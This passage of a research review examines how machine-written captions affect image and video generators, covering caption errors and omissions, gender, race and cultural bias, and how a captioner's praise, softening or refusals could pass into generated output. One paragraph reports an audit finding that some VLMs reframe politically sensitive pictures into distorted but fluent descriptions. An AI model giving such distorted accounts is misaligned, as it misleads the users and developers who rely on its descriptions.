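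| uform | 6.52 | 0.831 | 0.371 | 0.328 |

More detailed captions seem to produce better generators as long as the detail is mostly accurate. BLIP-2's sparse captions produced slightly better generators than uform's fuller but less accurate ones, though the margins are only 0.006 and 0.010, and the captions presumably differed in style as well. LLaVA's captions produced the best generators, with more than twice the detail of BLIP-2's and nearly the same accuracy. However, the accuracy check used a LLaVA model, which may have biased it towards LLaVA's captions.

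### Better captions for a video generator

The nearest equivalent for video is *VC4VG* (Du, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which divides what a caption should cover into five elements: the subject, the surroundings, movement, the camera, and style or atmosphere. The researchers then improved an open captioner, LLaVA-Video-7B, in two stages. First, they trained it on captions covering all five elements, which Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro had written for 200,000 clips. The second stage addressed the order of events, using 21,000 videos whose meaning changes when played backwards, such as someone opening or closing a door. Gemini expanded short captions that people had checked, and the captioner learned to prefer the caption for the correct direction over the reversed one.

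Annotators wrote 1,000 questions about a set of videos, and GPT-4o scored each caption by how fully it answered them. The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of the video generator CogVideoX-5B on the same 72,000 clips, each with captions from a different captioner. Three experts then compared videos from the copies without knowing which copy had made each one.

| Captioner | Movement (%) | Camera (%) | All questions (%) | New captioner's videos better / same / worse (%) |
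|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2-Caption | 27.8 | 9.7 | 36.2 | 37.5 / 51 / 11.5 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 32.8 | 19.3 | 46.2 | 61 / 28.5 / 10.5 |
| Improved captioner | 46.0 | 51.0 | 57.0 | |

The generator trained on the improved captions was better, mainly at showing subjects, surroundings and movement. This is good evidence that caption content matters in video, where controlled comparisons are scarce. However, the test prompts somewhat favour the new captioner, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote them and the captioner had learned from the same model.

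The comparison also shows that a higher caption score doesn't guarantee a better generator. LLaVA-Video's captions scored ten points higher than CogVLM2-Caption's, yet the generator trained on the new captioner's output beat the one trained on LLaVA-Video's captions by more than it beat the one trained on CogVLM2-Caption's. CogVLM2-Caption had written the captions for CogVideoX's original training, so the generator had already been trained on captions in that style. In this test, the familiar wording may have helped more than the extra detail in LLaVA-Video's captions.

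The caption score for camera work rose from 19.3% to 51.0%, but camera work in the videos hardly improved, with the experts judging it the same in about 98% of comparisons. Du and colleagues say that VLMs still have trouble following fine movement over time, and that the test prompts contained few complex camera moves. The experiment may therefore have missed a real gain.

### How often video captioners are wrong now

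In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five VLMs write dense captions for 500 videos, and people checked about 64,000 sentences against the footage. The average share of false sentences per caption was 24.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 26.5% for Qwen3-VL 32B, and between 39.5% and 44.9% for the other three. Between 86% and 94% of each model's captions contained at least one false sentence. Wrong actions, wrong order and wrong counts of repeated actions made up a substantial part of the errors.

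Captions of training clips probably contain fewer errors than this. The videos run from four seconds to 90 minutes and the captions average 579 words, whereas training clips usually last a few seconds and contain a single shot. Error rates rose with the complexity of the action and were high for videos with several scenes, whatever their length. Two of the weaker models also tended to repeat sentences, and the annotators counted a repeated sentence as false if it no longer matched the video.

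The results suggest that developers who check captions with a second VLM, as Thoker and colleagues did, would still let most errors into the training set. The best checker, Gemini 3 Flash, found on average only 37% of the false sentences in a caption when it had only the picture to work from. Models were even worse at checking their own captions. Gemini's score, which combines how many errors a model finds with how often the sentences it flags are actually false, was above 40 for other models' captions and 21.9 for its own. A checker from a different family is clearly better. Qwen3-VL's score on its own captions rose from 5.3 to 26.2 when it was paired with a model from another company.

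Lin and colleagues measured something closer to omission. In their test, VidCapQA, a language model that can't see the video answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions about it using only the caption. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro wrote captions that allowed 50.9% correct answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the paper gives 47.9% in one place and 51.8% in another. The captions preserved some kinds of information far better than others:

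| What the question is about | Correct from Seed 2.0 Pro's captions (%) |
|---|---|
| The video as a whole | 78.6 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 73.1 |
| Direction of movement | 66.2 |
| Order of events | 51.4 |
| Camera movement | 42.2 |
| Path of a moving object | 25.7 |
| Rotation | 14.5 |

A wrong answer may result from a false statement in the caption or from an omission, and Lin and colleagues made the test harder by removing every question that language models could guess without a caption. Still, a generator trained on such captions would get much less text about how things move than about what they look like. That would make paths and rotation hard to control with a prompt, although the researchers did not train a generator to test this.

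Captioning every second separately recovers more of this information. It raised Seed 2.0 Pro's accuracy to 57.6% but made the text very repetitive. Lin and colleagues' own method describes the first frame of a scene in full and then only what changes each second. A Qwen model trained on these descriptions of changes improved from 15.5% to 31.0% on paths and from 33.8% to 45.8% on the order of events, but fell from 45.8% to 41.7% on speed.

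### Proper names

Names are hard to caption because they usually can't be read off the screen. The captioner has to recognise the person, place or artist, or get the name from another source. If it writes "a man in a suit" for every clip of a politician, no caption connects the politician's name with his face. The text encoder may have learned the name in its own training, but the generator has no examples showing whom it refers to. Alt-text often included such names, so replacing it can remove some that the generator would otherwise have learned. This is one reason to keep some of the original text.

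Instructions can cause captions to omit names even when the captioner could supply them. A prompt that allows only observable evidence, like the one in *VidaForge*, discourages names that depend on outside knowledge. But a captioner that guesses may do worse. DALL-E 3's training captions, for example, included invented species.

Some developers give the captioner the names of subjects. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes image generators trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The developers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each photograph with its label, and told it to name the main subject from the label and describe only what was clearly visible. This way, the captioner doesn't have to identify a bird's species by eye. *VIVECaption* (2026) provides reference pictures of named characters so that a model can match them with the figures in an image. Its caption-grading instructions treat a missing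 or misidentified character as a severe error.

Training *Wan*'s captioner on pictures of celebrities and landmarks restored some names to its captions, but only those covered by the collected pictures. The generator may well not have learned the names of users' local politicians or buildings.

Developers could measure how many names the captions omit before training a generator on them. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to score captions of news footage. The method extracts the names of people, places and organisations from a reference description and counts how many reappear in the machine-written caption, accepting near matches such as "Boric" for "Gabriel Boric". The effect of missing names on the generator has not been tested. The DALL-E 3 case hints at an effect, but it involves both missing and invented names.

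### Whether stronger captioners solve the problem

Inherited faults may fade as captioners improve, and for still images there is good evidence of this. Oh and colleagues compared older public caption sets with new ones written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using two VLMs to check the first 64 words of each caption against the image. Depending on the dataset and the checker, 8% to 24% of the claims in the older captions lacked support, compared with 3% to 9% in the new ones. In a small human check, none of 111 judgements on the new captions was an outright "no", though about a fifth were "uncertain". For PixelProse, the older set released with *From Pixels to Prose*, 6 of 39 judgements were an outright "no".

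Replacing old captions is also practical. Oh and colleagues captioned about 490 million images in roughly 12,700 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips. Generators trained on captions from better captioners seem to perform better, as in the comparison of Qwen captioners for i1, although that comparison didn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

But developers tend to use part of the improvement to get longer, denser captions, which slows the decline in errors. When Oh and colleagues kept the captioner the same and changed only its instructions, the denser style raised the number of claims in the first 64 words from 11.3 to 15.2, and the share without support from 2.2% to 3.0%. Those words therefore contained almost twice as many unsupported claims, about 0.46 per caption instead of 0.25. Evidence from Cheng and colleagues indicates that the added detail may be worth the extra errors. Oh and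 colleagues' audit counts only the claims a caption makes, so it can't detect omissions.

Progress is likely to be slower for video. Kim and colleagues found that larger models within a family were better at spotting errors about objects and positions in a single frame, but improved much less on errors about actions, order and causes. They tested models on checking captions rather than writing them, but both tasks depend on following what happens over time. If captioning improves in the same way, video generators will keep learning mistakes about movement from captions after mistakes about objects have become rare. Whether captions name people will depend more on developers' instructions than on the captioner's ability, since even a model that recognises everyone will write "a man in a suit" if told not to use names.

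## How captions describe people

"A man in a suit", "a speaker at a podium" and "a man with white hair" can all be accurate captions for the same clip of a politician. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) write every caption as $y=f(x)$, where $x$ is the picture and $f$ is a "framing process" that determines which aspects of the picture the text covers.

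With people the choice is awkward, because much of what viewers take for granted about a stranger isn't strictly visible. In a hypothetical clip, someone in blue scrubs and a surgical mask, with brown skin and a long grey plait, comes out of a hospital room, sits down on a bench and closes their eyes. A captioner can report the visible evidence, guess what it means, or leave the matter out:

| Attribute | Visible evidence | Guess | Left out |
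|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | "with a long plait" | "a woman" | "a person" |
| Race | "with brown skin" | "a South Asian person" | No mention |
| Age | "with grey hair" | "in her sixties" | No mention |
| Occupation | "in blue scrubs" | "a nurse" | "someone in a corridor" |
| Mood | "closes their eyes" | "exhausted" or "grieving" | "sits down on a bench" |

For a clip of a masked person in scrubs sitting down, the caption "A masked person in scrubs sits down" is certainly accurate. "An exhausted nurse in her sixties rests on a bench" may also be accurate, but the clip doesn't show enough to confirm it. Such guesses matter when they follow a pattern. If a captioner writes "nurse" for masked staff with plaits and "doctor" for those with short hair, the generator learns to draw nurses with plaits, regardless of the staff's actual jobs.

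### Stated, guessed or left out

When a person's gender is clear, current VLMs rarely get it wrong. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, had six open VLMs caption 2,130 photographs from MS-COCO and 238 from a second set. Each photograph shows one person, and each set is half men and half women. A caption counted as wrong if it mentioned the other gender or both. The bias measure is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, so a negative number means more mistakes about women. It ranged from −1.69 to 0.19 percentage points on the first set and from −1.68 to 0.84 on the second. At worst, a captioner would misstate gender in about 17 more clips per thousand for women than for men.

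The same models showed much larger gender gaps when they had to choose a pronoun. Given a picture of a doctor with a patient, for example, they completed the phrase "the doctor and his/her patient". The gap was −45.36 points for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and +35.91 for Phi-3.5-vision. Models can avoid this choice in a plain caption, and Xiang and colleagues counted captions without any gender word as correct, so the small captioning gaps don't show how often the models left gender out.

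The researchers also put up to eight example pictures with captions into the prompt, a common way to show a model the desired style. Examples showing only men tended to raise the error rate for women, and examples showing only women tended to raise it for men. The effect was small in captioning. Phi-3.5-vision misstated the gender of 2.25% of women after eight male examples and 0.79% after eight female ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative of the model that Zeng and colleagues chose to caption the training images for i1, showed no such effect in captioning. Average CLIP scores were between 25 and 35 and changed by at most 0.67 across all these conditions, so developers who compare captioning prompts by quality scores alone would miss the shift.

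Incidental details can affect whether a caption mentions gender. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the example photographs with generated pictures but kept the gendered example captions, most of the models mentioned gender less often.

Figures of unclear gender are a harder case. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations. After a person had discarded any with visible signs of gender, they gave the rest to four VLMs with the request "Describe what this person is doing". Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost always answered in neutral terms, while LLaVA-v1.6 sometimes supplied a gender, usually male. The researchers then asked all four models to guess male or female in one word.

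| Occupation | Women among US workers (%) | LLaVA's free descriptions: male / female (%) | Forced guesses of "male", four models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 7.7 | 80 / 0 | 100 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 57 / 0 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 7 / 2 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 8 / 27 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 37 / 0 | 72–97 |

The models called most of the hairdressers male, so their guesses don't simply follow stereotypes. In one printed answer, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but guessed that the florist was a man. The neutral descriptions may partly reflect the request, which called the figure "this person". Even so, the contrast between those descriptions and the guesses suggests that the captioning prompt matters more than the model. A caption schema with a required gender field would make three mostly neutral captioners mostly guess "male".

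The figures in these pictures have no visible gender, so captions that guess "man" would mainly link the word to people seen from behind or under heavy gear. A generator trained on these captions wouldn't necessarily show more men, but a prompt for a male hairdresser might produce more hidden faces than a prompt for a female one. No experiment has tested this prediction.

People probably often look unclear to video captioners because developers shrink the frames. When Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M, they discarded any whose bounding box had a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. In a frame whose short side is 256 pixels, as in *VidaForge*, anyone narrower than about an eighth of that side falls below the limit.

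Race is less certain, even in a clear picture. Two people labelled the perceived race or ethnicity in 648 images for Girrbach and colleagues. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The project's automatic classifier agreed with them almost as well, at 0.638, and marked more than half of the people in the dataset as unclear. A captioner that routinely states race will therefore often make a claim that two viewers would disagree about.

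The alternative to a machine's description is usually alt-text, which has its own biases. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION's alt-text for 63 words connected with crime. In the images they found, the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level, the share perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share of men was 57% higher. They then used InternVL3-8B to write new descriptions of the roughly 200 million people in the dataset. These descriptions rarely contained crime words and were positive in tone overall. Recaptioning can thus remove some hostile associations that came from web pages, but it cannot change which pictures people put on the web. Weapons and the military were still among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men in the new descriptions.

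### The same images with three sets of captions

Researchers have to retrain a generator with different text to find out whether a captioner's treatment of gender affects it. Brack and colleagues did this with three of the Stable Diffusion copies described earlier, which had trained on the same images, one with alt-text, one with InternVL2's dense captions and one with its captions of random length. Each copy generated 100 images for each of 150 occupation prompts. The team used the FairFace classifier to label the apparent gender of the people in these images, then compared the share of men with the shares in the training images and in each set of captions.

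The machine-written captions mentioned men and women in about the same proportions as the images showed. According to the paper's supplement, the gender ratios in the dense and random-length captions were within 5% of each other for 91% of the occupations. The ratio in the alt-text was within 5% of the ratios in the machine-written captions for only about 10% of the occupations.

On average across occupations, both copies trained on machine-written captions produced men and women in nearly the same ratio as the training images. The copy trained on alt-text also moved toward that ratio, but not as far. In this experiment, recaptioning made the generator match its training images more closely. Those images showed more men than women, and all three copies generated more men than Stable Diffusion 1.1 had before the extra training.

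The alt-text copy also shows that outputs don't simply follow the gender words in captions. LAION's captions referred to men much less often than the machine-written ones did, yet the copy trained on them still shifted towards men. Selective mention, which Seshadri and colleagues found in similar data, could explain this. Suppose a training set contains 70 male and 30 female bakers, and the alt-text states gender for 14 of the men and 21 of the women. Men make up 40% of the bakers whose captions state a gender, but 86% of the other 65, whose captions resemble a neutral prompt such as "a baker". Counting gendered words can therefore give the opposite result from the formula.

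The alt-text copy shifted less than the others. Alt-text often doesn't mention what a person does, so this copy may have learned less about bakers from the pictures. Brack and colleagues did not test either explanation. They suspect that the images matter most, although the correlation was not strong, and that the captions and the already-trained text encoder also contribute.

Individual occupations could differ greatly from the average. Men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions but about 80% of those in the generated pictures. The dataset contained few psychologists, so the generator may have relied on what it had learned before. Captions are therefore unlikely to determine the share of men in rare occupations, at least in a training run this short.

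The result also depends on InternVL2 having described gender accurately. A captioner that guessed "male" for every unclear figure might not have brought the outputs so close to the images. The comparison covers only one small image generator, with one training run per set of captions. The same mechanism should operate in video, but these studies include no equivalent video experiment.

### Bias in Sora's videos

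For video, the evidence comes from finished generators. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, made 3,660 five-second videos with OpenAI's original Sora, in sets of 30. Their method, the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT), adapts a psychological test of implicit associations. It turns 20 frames from each video into CLIP vectors and averages them. For a video with vector $v$, the test computes

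$$s(v)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(v,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(v,b)$$

which is positive if the video resembles the videos in set $A$ more than those in set $B$. Here $A$ might be videos generated from pleasant words, such as "health" and "friend", and $B$ videos from unpleasant ones, such as "filth" and "grief". To compare two groups of people, $X$ and $Y$, the researchers divide the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores:

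$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| More pleasant group, compared with less pleasant group | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|
| Flowers, compared with insects | 1.54 |
| European Americans, compared with African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women, compared with men | 1.07 |
| European American men, compared with African American men | 1.41 |
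| African American women, compared with European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women, compared with European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The difference between European and African Americans is thus about three quarters as large as the one between flowers and insects. The prompts named the group to be shown, for example by asking for the face of an African American man on a grey background, so these figures measure how Sora portrayed people, not which groups it shows when the prompt doesn't name one. Sun and colleagues checked the method against human ratings of ten categories of picture and found a correlation of 0.91, but CLIP also learned from web data, and its own associations with race and gender may contribute to the figures.

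In a second test, the researchers generated Sora videos for 17 occupations and 7 awards without naming race or gender, and measured whether each set was closer to the videos of men or women, and to those of European or African Americans. Across the occupations, the gender effect sizes correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of workers who are men, and the race effect sizes at 0.83 with the percentage who are white. For the awards (the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award), the correlations were 0.88 with the share of winners who are male and 0.99 with the share who are not Black.

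The effect sizes can understate a gender skew, and they aren't percentages of men or women. Human raters judged that more than 27 of the 30 videos showed men for each of doctor, engineer and software developer, yet the effect sizes stayed below 0.5. The researchers attribute this to clothing, which also affects CLIP's vectors. They repeated part of the study with prompts for richer scenes, and human raters found the same patterns.

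Adding an instruction to avoid bias moved every set towards women and African Americans, including sets that didn't need the shift. Videos of nurses leaned even further towards women. Videos of janitors and postal workers went from leaning towards European Americans to leaning towards African Americans.

### Why the source is hard to find

A skew in the doctors Sora generates could come from the training footage, the captions, the text encoder or the enhancer that rewrites prompts. All four draw on material that reflects who holds which jobs, so a close correlation with employment statistics is consistent with any of these sources. Outsiders can't tell which is responsible because Sora's training data and weights are closed, and they can only enter prompts.

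Several teams have tried to isolate the text encoder's effect in other generators. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the open video generator Open-Sora. They measured whether CLIP's vectors for neutral prompts about an occupation lay closer to those for "male" or "female" versions of the same prompts. They also generated 100 videos from a neutral prompt for each of four occupations. The gender shown in the videos tended to match the vectors, with mostly men for "CEO" and "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse" and "teacher". Shifting the vectors towards a neutral point substantially reduced the bias.

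The evidence doesn't establish Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder is the primary source of the bias. It covers only four occupations, and Open-Sora's training videos may well show the same imbalances. The successful correction doesn't identify the cause either, because a generator that responds to the word "female" will show more women when its input is moved towards "female doctor", whatever originally biased it towards men.

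In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) trained a small image generator from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. They took the prompt vectors from an older word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector. In this embedding, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" (cosine similarities of 0.441 and 0.255), and "philosopher" is closer to "man". By Bayes' rule, an ideal generator would show 50% women for every group.

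| Prompt | Usable generated images | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 109 | 59.6 |
| "person" | 139 | 50.4 |
| "philosopher" | 130 | 44.6 |

Both skews are in the direction the vectors predict, and neither the images nor their labels can explain them. This is probably because a network does not fully distinguish prompts with similar vectors, so what it learned for "woman" affects its output for "nurse". But the samples are small enough that a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as the philosophers' about one time in four, and one as uneven as the nurses' about one time in twenty.

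The paper also proves a general version of the mechanism. Let $e(\cdot)$ be the vector for a prompt, $T$ the length of the denoising process, and $L$ the most that the network's output can change per unit of change in the vector. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}\left(p_{\text{nurse}},\,p_{\text{woman nurse}}\right)\le \sqrt{T}\,L\,\lVert e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{woman nurse})\rVert$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of images. If the two vectors nearly coincide, "nurse" must produce almost the same pictures as "woman nurse". Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness this requires an extremely strong condition, so the theorem says little about ordinary prompts, whose vectors are merely similar.

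In newer systems, the encoder and the enhancer partly overlap, because a language model interprets the prompt before its vectors reach the image network. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight image generators on 1,024 prompts about people in various jobs, generating ten images per prompt. They measured how far the results departed from an even mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, excluding anything the prompt specified. The four generators that process prompts with a language model or VLM produced more skewed results than the four that use older encoders.

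These two groups also differ in their training images and captions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. A test within the newer systems, each of which has a built-in instruction for how the language model should interpret prompts, is more informative. When the researchers removed this instruction, the vectors for neutral prompts became less strongly associated with one gender, and demographic bias in the images fell. Since the trained generator stayed the same, that part of the bias must have entered while the system was processing the prompt. Longer prompts and extra attributes also increased the bias. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

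A VLM may also pass associations to a generator without expressing them in its captions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined VLMs' internal vectors for each part of an unclear picture and checked whether the nearest words were male or female. The vectors were often closer to words for one gender even when the model's description was neutral, and changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink weakened the male association. Qwen-Image processes its prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four VLMs in that study, and so receives the model's vectors rather than its written descriptions. Qwen-Image had the highest bias score of the eight generators that Park and colleagues tested. However, Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured vectors for pictures, and vectors for prompts may behave differently.

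Attributing a bias properly would take a generator whose developers could change one part at a time:

| Possible source | What to change while the rest stays fixed | Closest existing evidence, all from still images |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | The share of men and women in clips of each occupation | Brack and colleagues: outputs mostly followed the images |
| Captions | The captioner or its instructions | Brack and colleagues: machine-written captions brought outputs closer to the images than alt-text did |
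| Text encoder | The encoder, followed by retraining | Kuchlous and colleagues: skewed outputs from balanced images |
| Prompt processing | The enhancer or built-in instruction, without retraining | Park and colleagues: less skew without the instruction |

Changing one part at a time may still mislead, because each part's effect depends on the others. The encoder matters most when every training caption states gender, as in the earlier doctor example. If the captions often leave gender out, replacing the encoder might change very little. A better experiment would train four generators on the same clips, one for each pairing of two captioners and two encoders. Researchers would then count the men and women in each generator's footage, with and without prompt rewriting, at fixed sampling settings. OpenAI could run this experiment on Sora, but anyone else would need an open model with published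 training clips.

### Words for dress, food and ceremony

Captions can also misidentify or omit a person's culture. Brack and colleagues print captions for a picture of a woman with a sword. The picture's alt-text mentions Disney's *Mulan*, a film based on a Chinese legend. LLaVA-Next 7B called the sword a "Japanese katana", and LLaVA-Next 34B called it a "tae kwon do sword", after the Korean martial art. InternVL2 wrote only that a warrior woman in a red robe wields a sword, which is accurate but doesn't mention a culture. A generator trained on captions like InternVL2's would learn to associate "red robe" with clothes from many countries, and would produce whichever was most common in its training footage.

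More specific words can mark a group as unusual. In the work of Girrbach and colleagues, InternVL3 describes a person at a podium in "traditional Middle Eastern attire, specifically a white thobe", with a headscarf and a black agal, the cord that holds the headscarf in place. The precise names are useful because they give users words for these garments. But "traditional" is an outsider's judgement, since many men in the Gulf wear a thobe to work, and captioners seldom describe a business suit as traditional Western attire.

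Labeling only some groups in captions changes what a generator produces for the unlabeled word. Suppose 700 of 1,000 wedding clips show a bride in white and the other 300 show a bride in red at a Hindu ceremony. If the captioner writes "a wedding" for the first kind and "a traditional Indian wedding" for the second, a generator that matches its training data perfectly will never show a bride in red for the prompt "a wedding". If the captioner instead gives every clip the short caption "a wedding" and a longer caption with the details, the same prompt will produce a bride in red 30% of the time, and users can still ask for either kind. The same applies to food, where one captioner might write "dumplings" and another "jiaozi".

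LAION contains hints of such a default. Girrbach and colleagues found that the topics most associated with white people were often general, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, while those for other groups more often involved a region's religions, sports or traditions. They read this as a sign that white people are treated as the norm in the dataset. Filtering can add to the effect. Chen, Hirota and colleagues note that the makers of CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images, removed anything named fewer than 100 times, which may have cut material about minority groups. Such a rule could exclude a word like "agal".

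None of these studies trained generators on the same pictures with different cultural wording. Brack and colleagues measured only gender, and Sun and colleagues used only English prompts and Western contexts. The formula predicts that the choice between "a wedding" and "a traditional Indian wedding" would matter, but the size of the effect in a real generator is unknown.

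## Whether norms and preferences pass to the generator

A captioner that writes "a wedding" for one ceremony and "a traditional Indian wedding" for another frames the two differently, even though both descriptions are accurate. If it calls one wedding "elegant" and the other "garish", it also expresses a norm, a judgement of what is good, proper or fit to be shown. Norms appear in what a captioner praises, softens or refuses to describe. They differ from descriptive habits, such as putting "beautiful" into every caption, because they depend on the clip. A captioner that uses "beautiful" mainly for new kitchens has a norm, at least in the minimal sense that its praise follows a pattern, which doesn't require the VLM to hold beliefs or feelings.

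The concern that generators inherit norms combines four claims:

1. Captioners have norms, which come from their training.
2. Their captions express these norms.
3. A generator trained on the captions learns the norms.
4. The norms then affect output that nobody asked for.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a captioner could have strong norms and still leave no trace of them in the generator.

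### Praise, softening and refusal

*Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset and policy for models that screen text for safety, includes a written norm for describing images. Text should not contain "vivid or explicit descriptions" of pictures unsuitable for all audiences, such as graphic violence, but it may give general information or a warning. The rule is for moderation models, but a VLM captioner trained to satisfy such a policy would probably describe an injury vaguely, even if its prompt asked for detail.

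Political norms are harder to spot. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) audits nine VLMs in 21,708 trials, using politically sensitive pictures and neutral prompts in Chinese and English. It separates refusal from reframing, in which a fluent description on the right topic gives a distorted account. A developer who searches captions for phrases like "I can't help with that" would find the refusals but miss the reframed descriptions. If Alibaba's Qwen models, which write captions for several open generators, reframe pictures, the distortion would enter the training data. However, politically sensitive pictures are probably a tiny part of that data.

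Praise is easier to document. Betker and colleagues print long captions for three pictures, including the bathroom with "luxurious" fittings. In the caption for a jar of rhubarb, the colours create "a beautiful contrast" and the gravel gives "a rustic feel". The caption for a quilt on an ironing board is more restrained, but still mentions "a vintage feel". The short captions for the same pictures contain no such phrases. The short and long captioners started from the same pretrained model, so the praise must have come from the small set of long captions used for fine-tuning, or from the greater length of the captions.

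ShareGPT4Video's captioner called a hotel room "cozy", which suggests that instructions may not remove evaluative wording. But the few printed samples don't show whether the praise is selective. To find out, researchers would have to count evaluative words over many captions and compare, for example, captions of old kitchens with captions of new ones.

### What selective praise does to a plain prompt

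Suppose that such a count did find a pattern. A training set has 1,000 kitchen clips, half of new kitchens and half of old ones. The captioner writes "a beautiful kitchen" for 300 of the new kitchens and 100 of the old, and "a kitchen" for the rest. An ideal generator would respond to the two phrases like this:

| Prompt | New kitchens in training | Old kitchens in training | New kitchens in the output | With a guidance weight of 3 |
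|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a beautiful kitchen" | 300 | 100 | 75% | 96% |
| "a kitchen" | 200 | 400 | 33% | 11% |

The generator has learned the captioner's preference, so "a beautiful kitchen" now mostly produces new kitchens. But "a kitchen" produces old ones more often than they appear in the training set, because the captioner called many of the new ones "beautiful" and left fewer of them with plain captions. Selective praise can therefore push output away from what the captioner favours when the prompt doesn't ask for beauty, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument. The effect would be weaker in a real network, because it treats similar phrases alike.

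A prompt enhancer can add preferences that users did not express. If it adds "beautiful" to every request for a kitchen, 75% of users get a new kitchen, although none asked for beauty or newness. OpenAI invites such additions by telling GPT-4, in its instructions for DALL-E 3, that users want "detailed, amazing images". One test prompt in the DALL-E 3 paper is a badly misspelt definition of a boat as a small vessel moved by oars, sails or an engine. GPT-4 corrected the spelling and added that the vessel "floats gracefully on a serene lake" in warm sunlight.

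In that example, the judgement that a boat should look graceful came from GPT-4, the prompt enhancer, not from the captioner. The generator had learned from the captions to associate words like "serene" with certain images, and GPT-4 then added the word to a prompt that didn't include it. This is the clearest documented way for evaluative wording to affect output when the user hasn't requested it. The example comes from still images, but video systems rewrite prompts in the same way, and Wan3.0's enhancer was trained to write from the captions themselves.

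### Softened captions and missing clips

Softened captions hide violent content from anyone who reads the training text, but they do not make the generator's output less violent. Suppose a captioner describes bloody crash scenes only as "a person lies beside a damaged car". A generator that matched its training data perfectly would show blood for that caption as often as the training clips with that caption do, and no prompt wording would reliably add or remove it.

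Refusals matter more when the developer drops the clips the captioner won't describe. By the earlier formula, captions alone leave an ideal generator's overall mix unchanged, but removing clips changes it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 demonstration clips show fighting. If the captioner refuses to describe 150 of those clips and the developer discards them, fighting falls from 20% of the set to 50 clips in 850, or about 6%. Generated demonstrations then look more peaceful however the prompt is worded, so the captioner's norms can affect even users who never type an evaluative word.

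A careless developer might instead keep the clips and use the refusals as captions. The generator would then learn to associate apologies with footage of fighting. This would do little harm, because hardly anyone prompts a video generator with an apology.

In *VidaForge*, hardly any clips failed at the captioning step, so outright refusals had almost no effect on the mix of clips. However, a refusal written into the required text fields would have passed the check. Other captioners and footage could give very different numbers.

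Developers' own filters probably remove far more. *Imagen 3* (2024), the report on a Google image generator, says that the team first removed unsafe, violent and low-quality images. The team also removed unsafe captions, but each image had both original and machine-written captions, so removing one did not necessarily remove the image. These filters express Google's own norms, which it wrote down and can change. A captioner's refusals could have a similar effect without anyone having chosen it.

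### "Rioters" and "demonstrators"

Some descriptive words also imply a judgement. Suppose two generators are trained on the same footage of a crowd moving towards a line of police, but one captioner writes "rioters" and the other writes "demonstrators". Have the generators learned different attitudes to the crowd?

Training gives the generators no way to learn an attitude, because the prediction error is the same whether the caption condemns the crowd or praises it. Each generator learns which visuals go with each word. If the prompt is "rioters", the first generator shows this crowd, and the second shows whatever else its captions called rioters, or something based on similar words. If the prompt is "a crowd in front of police", they should produce much the same video.

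The captioner's judgement does affect the generator's output when the captioner applies it unevenly. Suppose two political groups throw stones in 500 clips each. The captioner writes "rioters" for 400 clips of the group with red flags and 100 clips of the group with blue flags, and "demonstrators" for the rest. A user who asks for "rioters" will then see red flags 80% of the time, without having mentioned a flag. The generator reproduces the captioner's partisanship quite faithfully, but as an association between a word and a flag rather than as disapproval.

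The text encoder could spread the association further. It learned from ordinary text to give "rioters" a vector close to those of words such as "violent" and "criminal". A network trained to show red flags for "rioters" might therefore also show them more often for "a violent crowd", even if no caption contained that phrase. This is a guess based on how networks treat similar vectors, and no experiment has tested it with politically loaded captions.

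A generator can learn a captioner's norms in a weak sense, by learning which things the captioner praised or condemned. Learning them in a stronger sense would mean favouring what the captioner praised even when the prompt doesn't call for it, and nothing in caption training directly produces that.

### When an association could guide a robot

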